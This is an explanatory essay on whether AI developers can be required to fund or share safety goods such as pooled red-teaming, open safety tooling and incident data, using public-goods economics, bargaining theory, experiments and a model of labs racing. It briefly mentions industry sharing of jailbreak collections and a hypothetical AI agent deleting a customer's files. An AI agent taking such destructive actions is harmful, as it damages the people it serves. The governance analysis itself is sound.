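# Can AI developers be required to contribute to shared safety goods without their consent?

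## What are shared AI safety goods, and what would requiring contribution mean?

Shared AI safety goods are results of safety work that benefit AI developers and the public, whoever paid for them. One example is pooled red-teaming, where several developers share the testers, costs or findings of adversarial tests on AI models. Another is open safety tooling, which is free software and data for testing, monitoring or filtering AI systems. A third is incident data, which are records of harm, near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and unintended behaviour by AI systems, collected so that others can learn from them.

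Several different kinds of parties might contribute. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models. Many smaller companies train weaker models or build products on other developers' models. Open-weight developers, some of them large, publish their models' parameters (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can download and run the models. States fund research, run testing institutes and write the laws that could require the others to contribute.

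### Public, private and club goods

Economists sort goods by rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can stop people who don't pay from using it. Paul Samuelson brought the idea of non-rival use into modern economics in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added excludability as a criterion in 1959. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the usual definition today, which is that a public good is both non-rival and non-excludable. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good, and safety work includes examples of each.

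| | Owner can keep others out | Nobody can keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| One party's use leaves less for others | Private good: a grain of rice; an hour of an expert tester's time | Common resource: fish in the ocean; arguably, public trust in AI companies |
| One party's use leaves as much for others | Club good: a film in a cinema; test findings that circulate only among members | Public good: street lighting; a safety tool that anyone may download |

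Public trust fits less well than the rest. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, roughly as one trawler's catch leaves fewer fish for the others.

A good can also move from one category to another. Analogue radio was a public good until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid. Law can also make a good excludable, as when a patent restricts the use of an idea that anyone could otherwise copy. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, therefore treats non-rivalry as the main property and calls club goods "excludable public goods". A legislature could use compulsion to change a good's category, for example by ordering a club to publish what it now keeps to itself.

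### The three goods

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines red-teaming as the work of dedicated people who actively look for a model's vulnerabilities, limitations and openings for misuse. Most of the people who can do this at scale work for the AI labs, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). Companies that build applications on the labs' models may be unable or unwilling to run such tests, and trust that the models are safe enough. Developers could contribute model access, skilled staff time, money for outside testers, or their findings to a shared pool. The main reason to test across companies, according to Felstead (2025) in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is that each lab has its own blind spots. The developer whose model is tested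 benefits first, then any developer whose model has the same flaw, then the public.

Red-teaming differs from a textbook public good because whoever makes a finding can withhold it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in effect runs a club for sharing findings. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that they have confidentially exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards). A list of working jailbreaks would also help attackers, and the Forum considers some of its material too sensitive to publish. A law that pooled red-teaming findings might therefore have to require developers to join such a club and require the club to admit them, whereas for other safety goods it could simply order publication.

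Open safety tooling comes closest to a pure public good. Once a test suite or content filter is online, serving another user costs almost nothing, and the author cannot easily withdraw the copies. Developers, universities and state institutes all produce such tools, and they can contribute code, data, staff time or money. Small developers that could not afford to build the tools themselves probably gain most in proportion to their size. CORE Econ nevertheless classifies open-source software as an excludable good, since the author could have charged for it or kept it private. The tool is public because somebody chose to publish it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) identifies some safety research that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely, and sharing that research does not require a mandate.

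Incident data differ from tooling in two ways. First, they become more valuable as more organizations contribute. If ten companies each report that an AI agent deleted a customer's files, the reports may reveal a pattern that a single case would not. Second, developers hold many of the records, but so do the businesses that deploy AI, their customers, and journalists. Contributing means sharing a record and spending staff time to investigate the incident and write it up. This benefits everyone who runs a similar system and the people that system might have hurt.

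Even with more contributors, public incident databases would still have gaps. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a public database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it, and pass the record on; then the database has to pick the report up and find it within scope. Sudden, dramatic harm to articulate English-speaking consumers tends to get through, while harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English tends not to. A legal duty to report mainly affects whether records are passed on, and can do little about harm that nobody noticed.

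The other difference is that incident data expose whoever supplies them. Someone who pays towards a lighthouse loses only the money, whereas a company that reports its own failure gives material to regulators, rivals and people who may sue. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies hide forensic findings to avoid creating proof of their own negligence. Fear of revealing intellectual property has a similar effect, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents.

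### Is AI safety itself a public good?

Some scientists and officials apply the label to AI safety as a whole. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners, concludes that the label fits the goal of AI safety better than the means of achieving it. If advanced AI systems are safe, everyone is better protected, and no country or company can exclude others from that protection. The means fit the label only in part. Open-source evaluation tools can be used by one group without leaving less for others, but unlike clean air, they need people to build and maintain them, and the computing power and specialists behind them are rival and excludable.

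The main argument for calling AI safety a shared good is that doing so supports collective action. A company pays the full cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit, so markets will tend to supply too little safety. Treating safety as a shared good gives governments a reason to invest and coordinate, and lets them adapt institutions from climate policy and public health. Powerful states might also provide some safety measures out of self-interest, regardless of what other states do.

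Blomquist and colleagues, however, worry that the few developers and states with the power to act will feel less responsible if responsibility belongs to everyone. They also fear that companies will invest less in safety research if they must pay for it and then share the results. Poorer countries, which had little part in creating the problem, may also see safety requirements as an obstacle to their own development. The first worry seems to apply more to the slogan than to a well-drafted duty, since a levy or a reporting rule has to specify who owes what.

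Their most awkward objection is what they call the "safety-capability paradox", that some safety knowledge also makes AI systems more powerful. They say some work can be separated from capabilities, such as tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response procedures and shutdown mechanisms. They treat alignment research (getting systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), reliability improvements, and methods for supervising systems at scale as entangled with capabilities. This line is hard to draw consistently even within the paper, which uses interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, first as an example of entangled work and later as an example of work that developers can credibly separate.

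The paradox is a smaller problem for these three goods than for safety research at large, because monitoring tools, test protocols and incident documentation are mostly separable. Red-teaming findings are the exception, because rivals who read that a model can now do something dangerous also learn that it is possible. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers such "capabilities of concern" and lets recipients use them only for safety and security purposes. If membership were compulsory, somebody would have to enforce that limit.

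Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish goods by how individual efforts combine, which affects whom a law would need to reach. Some goods depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, some are only as strong as the weakest participant, and some need a single success that everybody can then use. Incident data seem to depend on the sum, because each missing contributor leaves a gap in the record. Tooling looks more like a single success, since one competent team could build the tool while the rest only help pay for it. Red-teaming partly depends on the weakest participant, because one untested model can cause harm that reaches everyone, however thoroughly the other developers tested theirs.

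### What counts as consent

An actor consents to an arrangement, as the term is used here, if it can refuse and be no worse off than before. Economists express this as a participation constraint, which requires that the benefits of joining, minus what the actor gives up, be at least as great as what it would have by staying out.

Suppose two developers could build a shared test suite for $15 million. The larger developer values it at $14 million and the smaller at $2 million, so together they value it at $1 million more than it costs. An equal levy would charge each $7.5 million, which would leave the smaller developer $5.5 million worse off and violate its participation constraint. If the larger instead paid $13.5 million and the smaller $1.5 million, each would come out $500,000 ahead, and both could agree.

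A compulsory contribution can still benefit the firms that make it. If a government imposed the $13.5 million and $1.5 million shares by law, both firms would gain, but the arrangement would still lack consent because neither could decline without a penalty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a similar case, suggesting that an insurance mandate might raise frontier developers' profits by sparing them an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the public backlash that would follow.

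The test also helps classify arrangements that are called voluntary. If a club shares its findings only with members, a developer that refuses to join may fall behind them, but it is no worse off than before. If a government tells a developer to join or lose contracts it already has, refusing does make the developer worse off than before, so the arrangement is compulsory even if it is called voluntary.

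### Four duties that often run together

A law requiring developers to contribute to safety could mean several different things. The most familiar is a duty to make one's own product safe. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, mitigate the risks and report. Felstead credits such provisions with raising the minimum standard of safety practice. Evaluation and mitigation protect the public, but a developer can do both without giving other developers any test results, tools or money. A government that can impose this duty may therefore still lack the power to make companies supply goods to one another.

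A duty to pay into a common fund requires less involvement and more money. The usual way to impose it is a levy, a compulsory payment by the members of an industry for a stated purpose. John Stuart Mill defended a levy for lighthouses in 1848, arguing that nobody could charge passing ships for the light. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible bases for a tax, including AI companies' revenue and the tokens (fragments of text) that their models process. A tax on either would be a levy in this sense only if the law reserved the proceeds for a purpose such as safety tools.

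Developers could also contribute models instead of money. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that each lab train a small model to imitate its large one and publish the small one, so that outside researchers can study it and develop safety methods that carry over to the large one. According to the proposal, the added expense would be one training run for the small model. A developer would probably also count whatever its competitors learned from that model as a loss.

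Developers could also be required to hand over information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, which is ongoing, runs in both directions and depends on trust, from incident reporting, which usually runs one way, from a company to an authority, after a specific event. An incident report may help the regulator, but other developers learn nothing from it until someone passes the lesson on. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that harm triggers the duty to report under Article 73 of the AI Act, so the duty doesn't cover a security flaw that has not yet hurt anyone. Near misses would often go unreported for the same reason. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests mandatory reporting for model developers and voluntary reporting for the businesses and people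 who use the models.

The most intrusive requirement would be to open one's models to testers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal law, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, modeled on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested frontier models for three years, works in partnership with developers, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not want to mandate requirements. Compulsory access produces a shared good only when other developers can use the findings. An examiner who checks a company's safeguards and tells only the government is enforcing product safety.

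These duties would affect developers unequally. A frontier developer can spare testers and money but has the most secrets to lose by giving outsiders access. A small company could manage a levy proportional to its revenue but might struggle to lend even one engineer. An open-weight developer already lets anyone test its model, but it sees little of how people use copies on their own machines, so it would have few incidents to report even under a strict law.

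## Why do developers contribute too little when each decides alone?

Developers probably don't pay for all the shared safety work that is worth its cost, because each pays the full cost of what it contributes and gets only part of the benefit. If they did, there would be little point in requiring them to contribute.

Suppose five developers can put money into a common test suite, and each dollar contributed returns 40 cents of benefit to each of the five, including the giver. Each dollar then produces $2 of benefit for the group, but the giver loses 60 cents. If each developer has $10 million and all give everything, each ends up with benefits worth $20 million. A developer that keeps its money while the other four give does better, with its own $10 million plus $16 million in benefits. A developer that gives when nobody else does turns its $10 million into $4 million. Keeping the money pays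 better whatever the others do, so all five keep it, and each ends up with $10 million instead of $20 million.

Nobody in this example is indifferent to safety. All five would vote for a rule that made everyone pay.

### How much is enough?

The example assumes that every dollar does as much good as the last. In practice the first tests probably catch the worst flaws and later ones catch less, so at some point the group should stop. Samuelson worked out where. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls the result the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis: an efficient supply requires that everyone's marginal benefits, added together, equal the marginal cost. A marginal benefit here is the amount of money someone would give up for slightly more of the good. With n beneficiaries the condition is

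MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC,

whereas developer i, deciding alone, stops where MBᵢ = MC. The table shows the difference for a test suite whose value tails off.

| Spending on the suite | Worth to each developer | Worth to all five |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $1.2 million | $6 million |
| Second $1 million | $0.8 million | $4 million |
| Third $1 million | $0.4 million | $2 million |
| Fourth $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |

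The five developers should together spend $3 million on testing. A single developer would pay for the first million if it had to, since that would bring it $1.2 million, but it wouldn't pay for the second. So $2 million of testing that would have been worth $6 million never happens. Developers can therefore contribute something and still contribute too little, so some voluntary safety work doesn't prove that there is enough of it.

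Samuelson's sum also covers everyone who benefits, which for AI safety includes users and bystanders. Even five developers who cooperated perfectly would contribute too little if they counted only their own gains. However, the rule assumes that a government can raise the money without distorting anyone's behaviour, and a levy on AI revenue would probably distort some.

### Large groups and large members

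*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) gives the most influential account of how group size matters. Olson starts by asking whether any single member would pay for the whole good. A member gains from paying alone when F × V is greater than C, where V is the good's value to the group, F is the fraction of that value the member receives, and C is the good's cost. Suppose an incident database costs $20 million and is worth $100 million to the industry. A developer that receives a quarter of the benefit would build it alone and come out $5 million ahead. If ten developers share the benefit equally, each receives only $10 million, so nobody builds the database, although it is worth five times its cost.

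On this account, larger groups provide less of the good because each member's share of the benefit tends to be smaller. Start-up costs add to the problem. A database needs staff, forms and legal terms before it receives its first report, so the first unit of the good is unusually expensive, and somebody has to pay for it before anyone benefits.

A member with a large enough stake may supply the good alone, but it will spend too little. If it receives a quarter of the benefit, it stops spending when one more dollar would bring it only a dollar of benefit, even though that dollar would bring the group four. The other members can use what it has bought, so they have no reason to add anything. Olson concluded that small members tend to exploit large ones. In the earlier example, a $15 million test suite was worth $14 million to a large developer and $2 million to a small one, so neither would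 build it alone. If the suite had cost $12 million, the large developer would have built it and the small one would have received its $2 million benefit for free.

Olson's claim about numbers needs a qualification. A member's fraction of the benefit falls as the group grows, but if the good is non-rival, the member's benefit in dollars may not. When ten more companies download a safety tool, its author benefits from it as much as before. The political scientist John Chamberlin showed in 1974 that a larger group can supply more of a purely public good in total, even though each member gives less, if people want more of the good as they get richer. The total can still fall further short of what would be best for the group, because every new member adds benefits that the contributors ignore.

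### Why public money may not add up

Government contributions may not make up the difference when developers give too little. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed in 1986 that such contributions can leave the total unchanged. Suppose two developers each give $5 million to a safety fund. The government then taxes each of them $2 million and pays the $4 million into the same fund. If each developer cuts its gift to $3 million, the fund still holds $10 million and both have as much left for themselves as before. They were content with that outcome before the tax, so they have no reason to change it now. Public money has crowded out private money one for one. Lecture notes from the University of Pisa (2017) trace this result to Peter Warr's work in the early 1980s.

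The result depends on several conditions. The tax must fall only on developers that already contribute, and each developer's tax can't exceed what it was giving, because nobody can cut a gift below zero. If the government also taxes a third developer that gave nothing, the total rises, even if the first two cut back somewhat. The contributors must also care only about the size of the fund. A company that publishes a safety tool under its own name gets credit it wouldn't get for paying a tax, so it might keep publishing. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less or more than one for one.

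A levy that collects only from the leading developers, and takes less than they already spend on shared safety work, might add little to the total, because they could cut their voluntary spending by the same amount. A levy that reaches companies now giving nothing would do more. There may be many such companies, since, according to the Pisa notes, the richer party may be the only contributor when resources are very unequal.

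### What happens in experiments

Economists have tested how group size affects contributions. In the standard experiment, each player receives some money every round and divides it between a private account and a group account. Money in the private account keeps its value, while each unit in the group account pays a fixed return to every member. As in the five-developer example, that return is less than one unit for the giver but adds up to more than one unit for the group. Purely self-interested players should put nothing in the group account, whatever the size of the group.

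Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups did worse at providing public goods when each member's return fell as the group grew. When they compared groups of four and ten with the same return per member, they found no statistical evidence that size alone made groups do worse.

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) tested larger groups, reporting 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Most of the students played one round every few days for extra course credit, and some played for cash in a single session. When each contributed token returned 30 percent of its value to every member, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. At 75 percent, size made no clear difference. Groups of 100 were still contributing 30 to 40 percent of their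 tokens in the later rounds, even though the software counted anyone who missed a round as giving nothing. Individual contributions varied widely, and in the last round more than a third of the members of two groups of 100 gave nothing, while 15 to 20 percent gave everything.

But a return of 30 percent is high for a group of 100, since each token contributed then yields the group 30 times its value. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 3 percent in groups of 40, contributions declined steeply. That setting is closer to what Olson had in mind. In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) explored it with 5,160 participants to test Olson's claim that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest". They linked four German laboratories so that up to 100 people could play at once for cash, and gave each player 1.20 euros in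 each of ten rounds. The table shows some of their results, with contributions as a share of what players had.

| Group size | Return to each member per euro | Return to the whole group per euro | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | €0.25 | €2.00 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 20 | €0.06 | €1.20 | 25.3% | 4.5% | 12.0% |
| 30 | €0.04 | €1.20 | 26.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
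| 40 | €0.12 | €4.80 | 41.9% | 18.3% | 30.6% |
| 60 | €0.02 | €1.20 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | €0.04 | €2.40 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | €0.02 | €2.00 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | €0.04 | €4.00 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

Contributions do not simply fall as groups grow. With the same return per member, groups of 100 gave slightly more than groups of 60. Doubling that return from 2 to 4 cents per euro had a much larger effect than adding 40 people. Where a euro brought the whole group only €1.20, contributions averaged 10 to 12 percent whether the group had 20, 30 or 60 members. Weimann and colleagues suggest that people give more when the advantage of everyone giving is obvious. They measure how obvious it is by how far the return per member exceeds the break-even point, which is one divided by the number of members.

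Their conclusion that Olson was wrong about large groups seems a little strong. By the last round, the groups of 60 and 100 in the table gave between 3 and 8 percent, while groups of eight gave almost 13 percent. The experiments also leave out some advantages that Olson attributed to small groups. The players were anonymous and had equal stakes, whereas the heads of a few frontier developers know one another, can talk, and would notice who did not contribute. Students with a few euros at stake may also be more generous than a company that answers to shareholders.

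The experiments do support the basic prediction of undersupply. In every group in the table, players gave less than a third of what would have made the group richest, and they gave less as they learned what others did. For developers, the number of companies probably matters less than how much of a contribution's benefit returns to the company that makes it.

### Weakest links and best shots

In all of these experiments, the good depends on the total contributed. Other goods depend on the weakest participant, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer called weakest-link goods in 1983, or on a single success, which he called best-shot goods. In both cases a developer has different reasons to hold back.

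Suppose, as a weakest-link case, that attackers who want help making a weapon try every model and use the one with the poorest safeguards. If four developers test their safeguards thoroughly and the fifth doesn't, the public gets roughly the fifth developer's level of protection. Free riding then makes little sense, because a developer that cuts its effort reduces everyone's protection, including its own. Every developer can be pivotal, meaning its choice decides whether the group gets the good. But no developer has a reason to do more than the least careful one, so if all of them expect a low standard, all of them may settle for it. A company that lacks the money or doesn't care about the good can keep protection low for everyone. For such goods, a minimum standard, or help for the company that can't meet it, improves protection more than extra spending by a leader.

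With a best-shot good, such as a tool for detecting dangerous requests, four inferior versions add almost nothing to an excellent one. Suppose the tool costs $10 million and is worth $12 million to each of five developers. Any of them would build it if nobody else did, but each would rather wait for another to do it, and two might build it at once. They mainly need to agree on who builds it. If the tool is worth only $4 million to each, nobody builds it, although it would be worth $20 million to the group. They then need to pool money and give it to the team most likely to succeed.

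The case for compulsion therefore differs among the three goods. A law on incident data would have to overcome ordinary free riding, a law on red-teaming would have to reach the least careful developer, and a law on tooling would mainly have to fund a capable builder. Tools also need maintenance, though, which seems to depend more on developers' combined contributions.

### When the beneficiaries are rivals

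The calculations so far have ignored competition among the five developers in the first example. Suppose a developer loses 10 cents of business for every dollar of benefit to a rival. A dollar contributed to the common test suite brings the four rivals $1.60 in total, so the contributor loses another 16 cents, for a total of 76 cents. For some goods, the benefit of avoiding the backlash from a rival's disaster could outweigh that loss.

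Companies in many competitive industries make reasonably safe products, and customers, courts and regulators normally give them reasons to. In the talk *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, Askell asks why competition should be more dangerous in AI. Askell argues that competition can push investment in safety below the level that would be best for society when the incentives to make products safe are too weak, for instance because buyers can't judge how safe a product is. Even strong incentives mostly reward a company for the safety of its own product and do little to reward it for improving the safety of a rival's.

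Rivalry also affects how fast developers go. When an open letter in 2023 asked AI labs to pause, the philosopher Juvshik noted in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* that companies which carried on could get ahead and would still benefit from others' caution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem mathematically, using illustrative numbers.

The model covers three labs from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A lab that devotes a larger share reaches the final stage sooner, but safety knowledge has less time to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

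When one of the three labs speeds up, the added danger falls on all three businesses, but the lab counts only the threat to its own, a third of the total. With N labs, each counts one Nth. No lab counts losses to the public. The lab that speeds up also keeps the whole benefit of arriving early and improves its odds of winning commercial leadership at the others' expense.

Gan expresses the result as a hurdle: how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. A rule that binds all the labs in their joint interest accepts the month if the reduction is at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A lab deciding alone requires

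N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves its odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half. Counting only a third of the danger raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75 percent, and the contest for the prize adds another 7.5 points. The total, about 8.3 percent, is 33 times what the labs would require together.

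In this calibration, racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that cut capability research to 0.06 percent of their computing power, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to about 6 percent. A rule that could delay the labs by no more than a year would reduce the probability only to 47 percent.

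Gan also models a requirement that every lab devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety research, up from 5 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent, but racing labs put all their remaining computing power into capabilities, which offsets part of the gain. With the same safety share and a coordinated pace, the probability would be 4.1 percent. The model counts only each lab's own safety work, so one lab's findings can't protect another. It therefore shows a limit on compulsory safety effort but doesn't measure what sharing the results would add.

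Restraint by one lab achieves little more than a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound everyone:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share in response | Catastrophe probability, one lab restrained | Catastrophe probability, rule binds all | Part of the common rule's reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
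| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down somewhat, but far less than the restrained lab. A promise by all three to slow down wouldn't hold either, because each would gain by breaking it. For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race unchanged.

In the model, sharing with rivals does not always weaken a lab's incentives. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But real labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing would help foreign competitors, which the model omits.

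The numbers depend heavily on Gan's inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from judgments in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research and then chooses κ to produce that behaviour, so the model isn't independent evidence that the contest is so intense. In the model, each lab also keeps the research share it first picks, revenue from customers during the race doesn't count, and the danger ends when the period does.

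If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, a gap of 21 points, compared with 69 in the main case. The contest accounts for 44 percent of this gap, down from 65 percent in the main case, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. The rest comes from labs ignoring the danger they impose on each other. If the starting probability is below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed behaviour, because impatience and the ignored danger would lead labs to spend more than half their computing power on capability research even with no prize for finishing first.

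## Why do bargained agreements fail as the number of developers grows?

Developers that contribute too little on their own could sign a contract requiring them all to contribute more. Such contracts often fail because a developer can stay out of the negotiation and still use what the others provide, while one that takes part can understate how much it values the good in order to contribute less. Both problems usually get worse as more parties have to agree, though staying out can already do serious damage in a group of four.

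### What the Coase theorem promises

The best-known argument for leaving such problems to contracts comes from a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. His main example was a rancher whose cattle eat a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, she stops adding cattle when one more steer would destroy crops worth more than the profit it brings. If she doesn't have to pay, the farmer will pay her to keep fewer cattle, and the herd ends up the same size. The general claim, which economists call the Coase theorem, is that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome, one where nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

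According to *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2020), the theorem assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs, act rationally and can make a deal for free. It also assumes that what they want doesn't depend on whether they already hold the right in question or on how much money changes hands. Coase doubted that these conditions held in most situations, and he thought agreement was easier with fewer parties.

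People bargain well when the conditions roughly hold. Deryugina and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer with groups of two or three people. One or two members had the right to choose everybody's payoffs, and the others could offer them money to choose differently. When everyone knew the payoffs and a single person held the right, 89.5 percent of 114 decisions were efficient. The percentage was substantially lower when players had limited information and two people held the right jointly.

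The Coase theorem also has a gap for public goods. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) points out that Coase's examples all involved harm between two parties, so free riding never came up. A farmer whose crops are trampled by a rancher's cattle can't protect them by refusing to negotiate, but a developer that refuses to negotiate over a shared safety tool may well get the tool anyway.

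### Staying away from the table

In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) argue that a truly voluntary agreement has two stages. First, each party decides on its own whether to take part. Then the participants bargain as Coase described and reach the best deal for themselves. Earlier writers had looked only at the bargaining stage.

Suppose six developers would each gain $10 million from a monitoring tool that costs $25 million. Two developers would together gain too little to cover the cost, but three would gain enough. Each developer decides whether to attend a meeting without knowing who else will come. If at least three attend, they build the tool and split the cost equally, and all six developers can use it. Otherwise, nobody builds it.

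| Other developers attending | Gain from attending | Gain from staying away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $1.67 million | $0 |
| 3 | $3.75 million | $10 million |
| 4 | $5 million | $10 million |
| 5 | $5.83 million | $10 million |

A developer gains from attending only when exactly two others attend, because its attendance then decides the outcome. If more attend, it would have done better if it had stayed away.

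The tool gets built in some equilibria (outcomes where no developer could do better by changing only its own choice). In these, three developers attend and three don't. But there are 20 possible sets of three, and every developer would rather be outside the set, with $10 million, than inside it, with $1.67 million. With twelve developers, there are 220 possible sets. Much of the theory therefore concerns symmetric equilibria, in which identical parties all attend with the same probability, p.

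For developers to be willing to leave the decision to chance, attending and staying away must pay the same on average. Writing P(k) for the probability that exactly k of the other five attend, the condition in millions of dollars is

1.67 × P(2) = 6.25 × P(3) + 5 × P(4) + 4.17 × P(5).

On the left is the gain from being pivotal. On the right is the share of the cost that a developer pays although the tool would have existed without it. Since P(k) is the binomial probability C(5,k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ, dividing both sides by p²(1 − p)³ and writing r for p/(1 − p) gives

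16.67 = 62.5r + 25r² + 4.17r³.

The solution is r ≈ 0.242, so p ≈ 0.195. Each developer attends about one time in five, and the chance that at least three of the six attend is about 9 percent. The same calculation for other group sizes, with the benefit and the cost unchanged, gives these results:

| Developers | Chance that each attends | Chance that the tool gets built | Average gain per developer | Gain per developer if all attended |
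|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | $1.67 million | $1.67 million |
| 4 | 44% | 23% | $0.88 million | $3.75 million |
| 5 | 27% | 13% | $0.64 million | $5.00 million |
| 6 | 20% | 9% | $0.54 million | $5.83 million |
| 12 | 7% | 5% | $0.40 million | $7.92 million |

With three developers, each one's participation is necessary, so all three take part. Adding a fourth makes the tool cheaper for each developer but cuts the chance of getting it to less than one in four. Going from six developers to twelve lowers that chance much less, mostly because it is already low with six.

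*Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) proves that the decline is general in a related game, where contributors pay a fixed amount and lose it if too few join. In the best symmetric equilibrium, both the chance of success and each member's expected gain fall as the group grows, if the number of contributors needed stays the same. For example, if success takes six contributors and contributing costs 20 percent of the benefit, a group of more than 22 has no chance of success in such an equilibrium. If contributing costs less than about 17.5 percent, some chance remains however large the group is.

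Small negotiating costs can also prevent agreement. In the six-developer example, nobody attending is also an equilibrium, because a developer who attends alone achieves nothing. If sending a negotiating team cost each developer $80,000, less than 1 percent of what the tool is worth to it, this would be the only symmetric equilibrium left. In Dixit and Olson's own model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

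They also outline a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency. In this game, it would have to target the choice to stay away. If a law required all six developers to negotiate and prevented them from leaving and using the tool for free, each would gain $5.83 million from an equal split, and the law wouldn't need to set anyone's payment. Requiring only attendance would do little, because a developer could attend, refuse every offer and use the tool later.

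Instead of relying on a law, a group might threaten to build nothing unless every developer attends. All six would then attend, because the tool would not be built if any of them stayed away. But if only five attended, they could still make $25 million between them by building the tool, so the sixth has little reason to believe the threat. A contract that takes effect only with enough signatures is partly an attempt to make such threats credible. *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis, concludes that without fines or a credible threat of this kind, even a well-designed scheme still faces the ordinary free-rider problem.

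In a small group, unequal shares can sometimes make everyone willing to pay. In one of the chapter's examples, two people share a good, and the efficient amount of it costs 40. If each owes 20, the first does better by withholding payment, since the other's money still buys half the good. If the first owes 30 and the second 10, the first would lose three quarters of the good by withholding, and both prefer to pay. A group can assign such a large share to one or two members but not to everyone. As the chapter's model economies gain members, the outcomes from which nobody wants to withdraw shrink towards no provision.

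In *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, Hong and Lim (2016) had laboratory subjects play the two-stage game. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson's theory predicted, and the difference was greatest in larger groups. That may be mainly because the theory predicts such poor results for large groups, not because they did well. Letting the players talk beforehand gave little help in coordinating on who should join, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that summits and forums will get developers to join an agreement.

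Being able to exclude non-payers doesn't always remove the temptation to stay out of an agreement either. Ellingsen and Paltseva imagine two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. They do best by sharing the cost of the good cable equally, which leaves each with a gain of 8. But if the first family refuses to take part, the second will buy the poor cable and sell the first access to it, since excluding the first would earn it nothing. If they split the value of that access equally, the first family gains 10 and the second 5, so the first does better by refusing. The example has real counterparts on islands near Stockholm.

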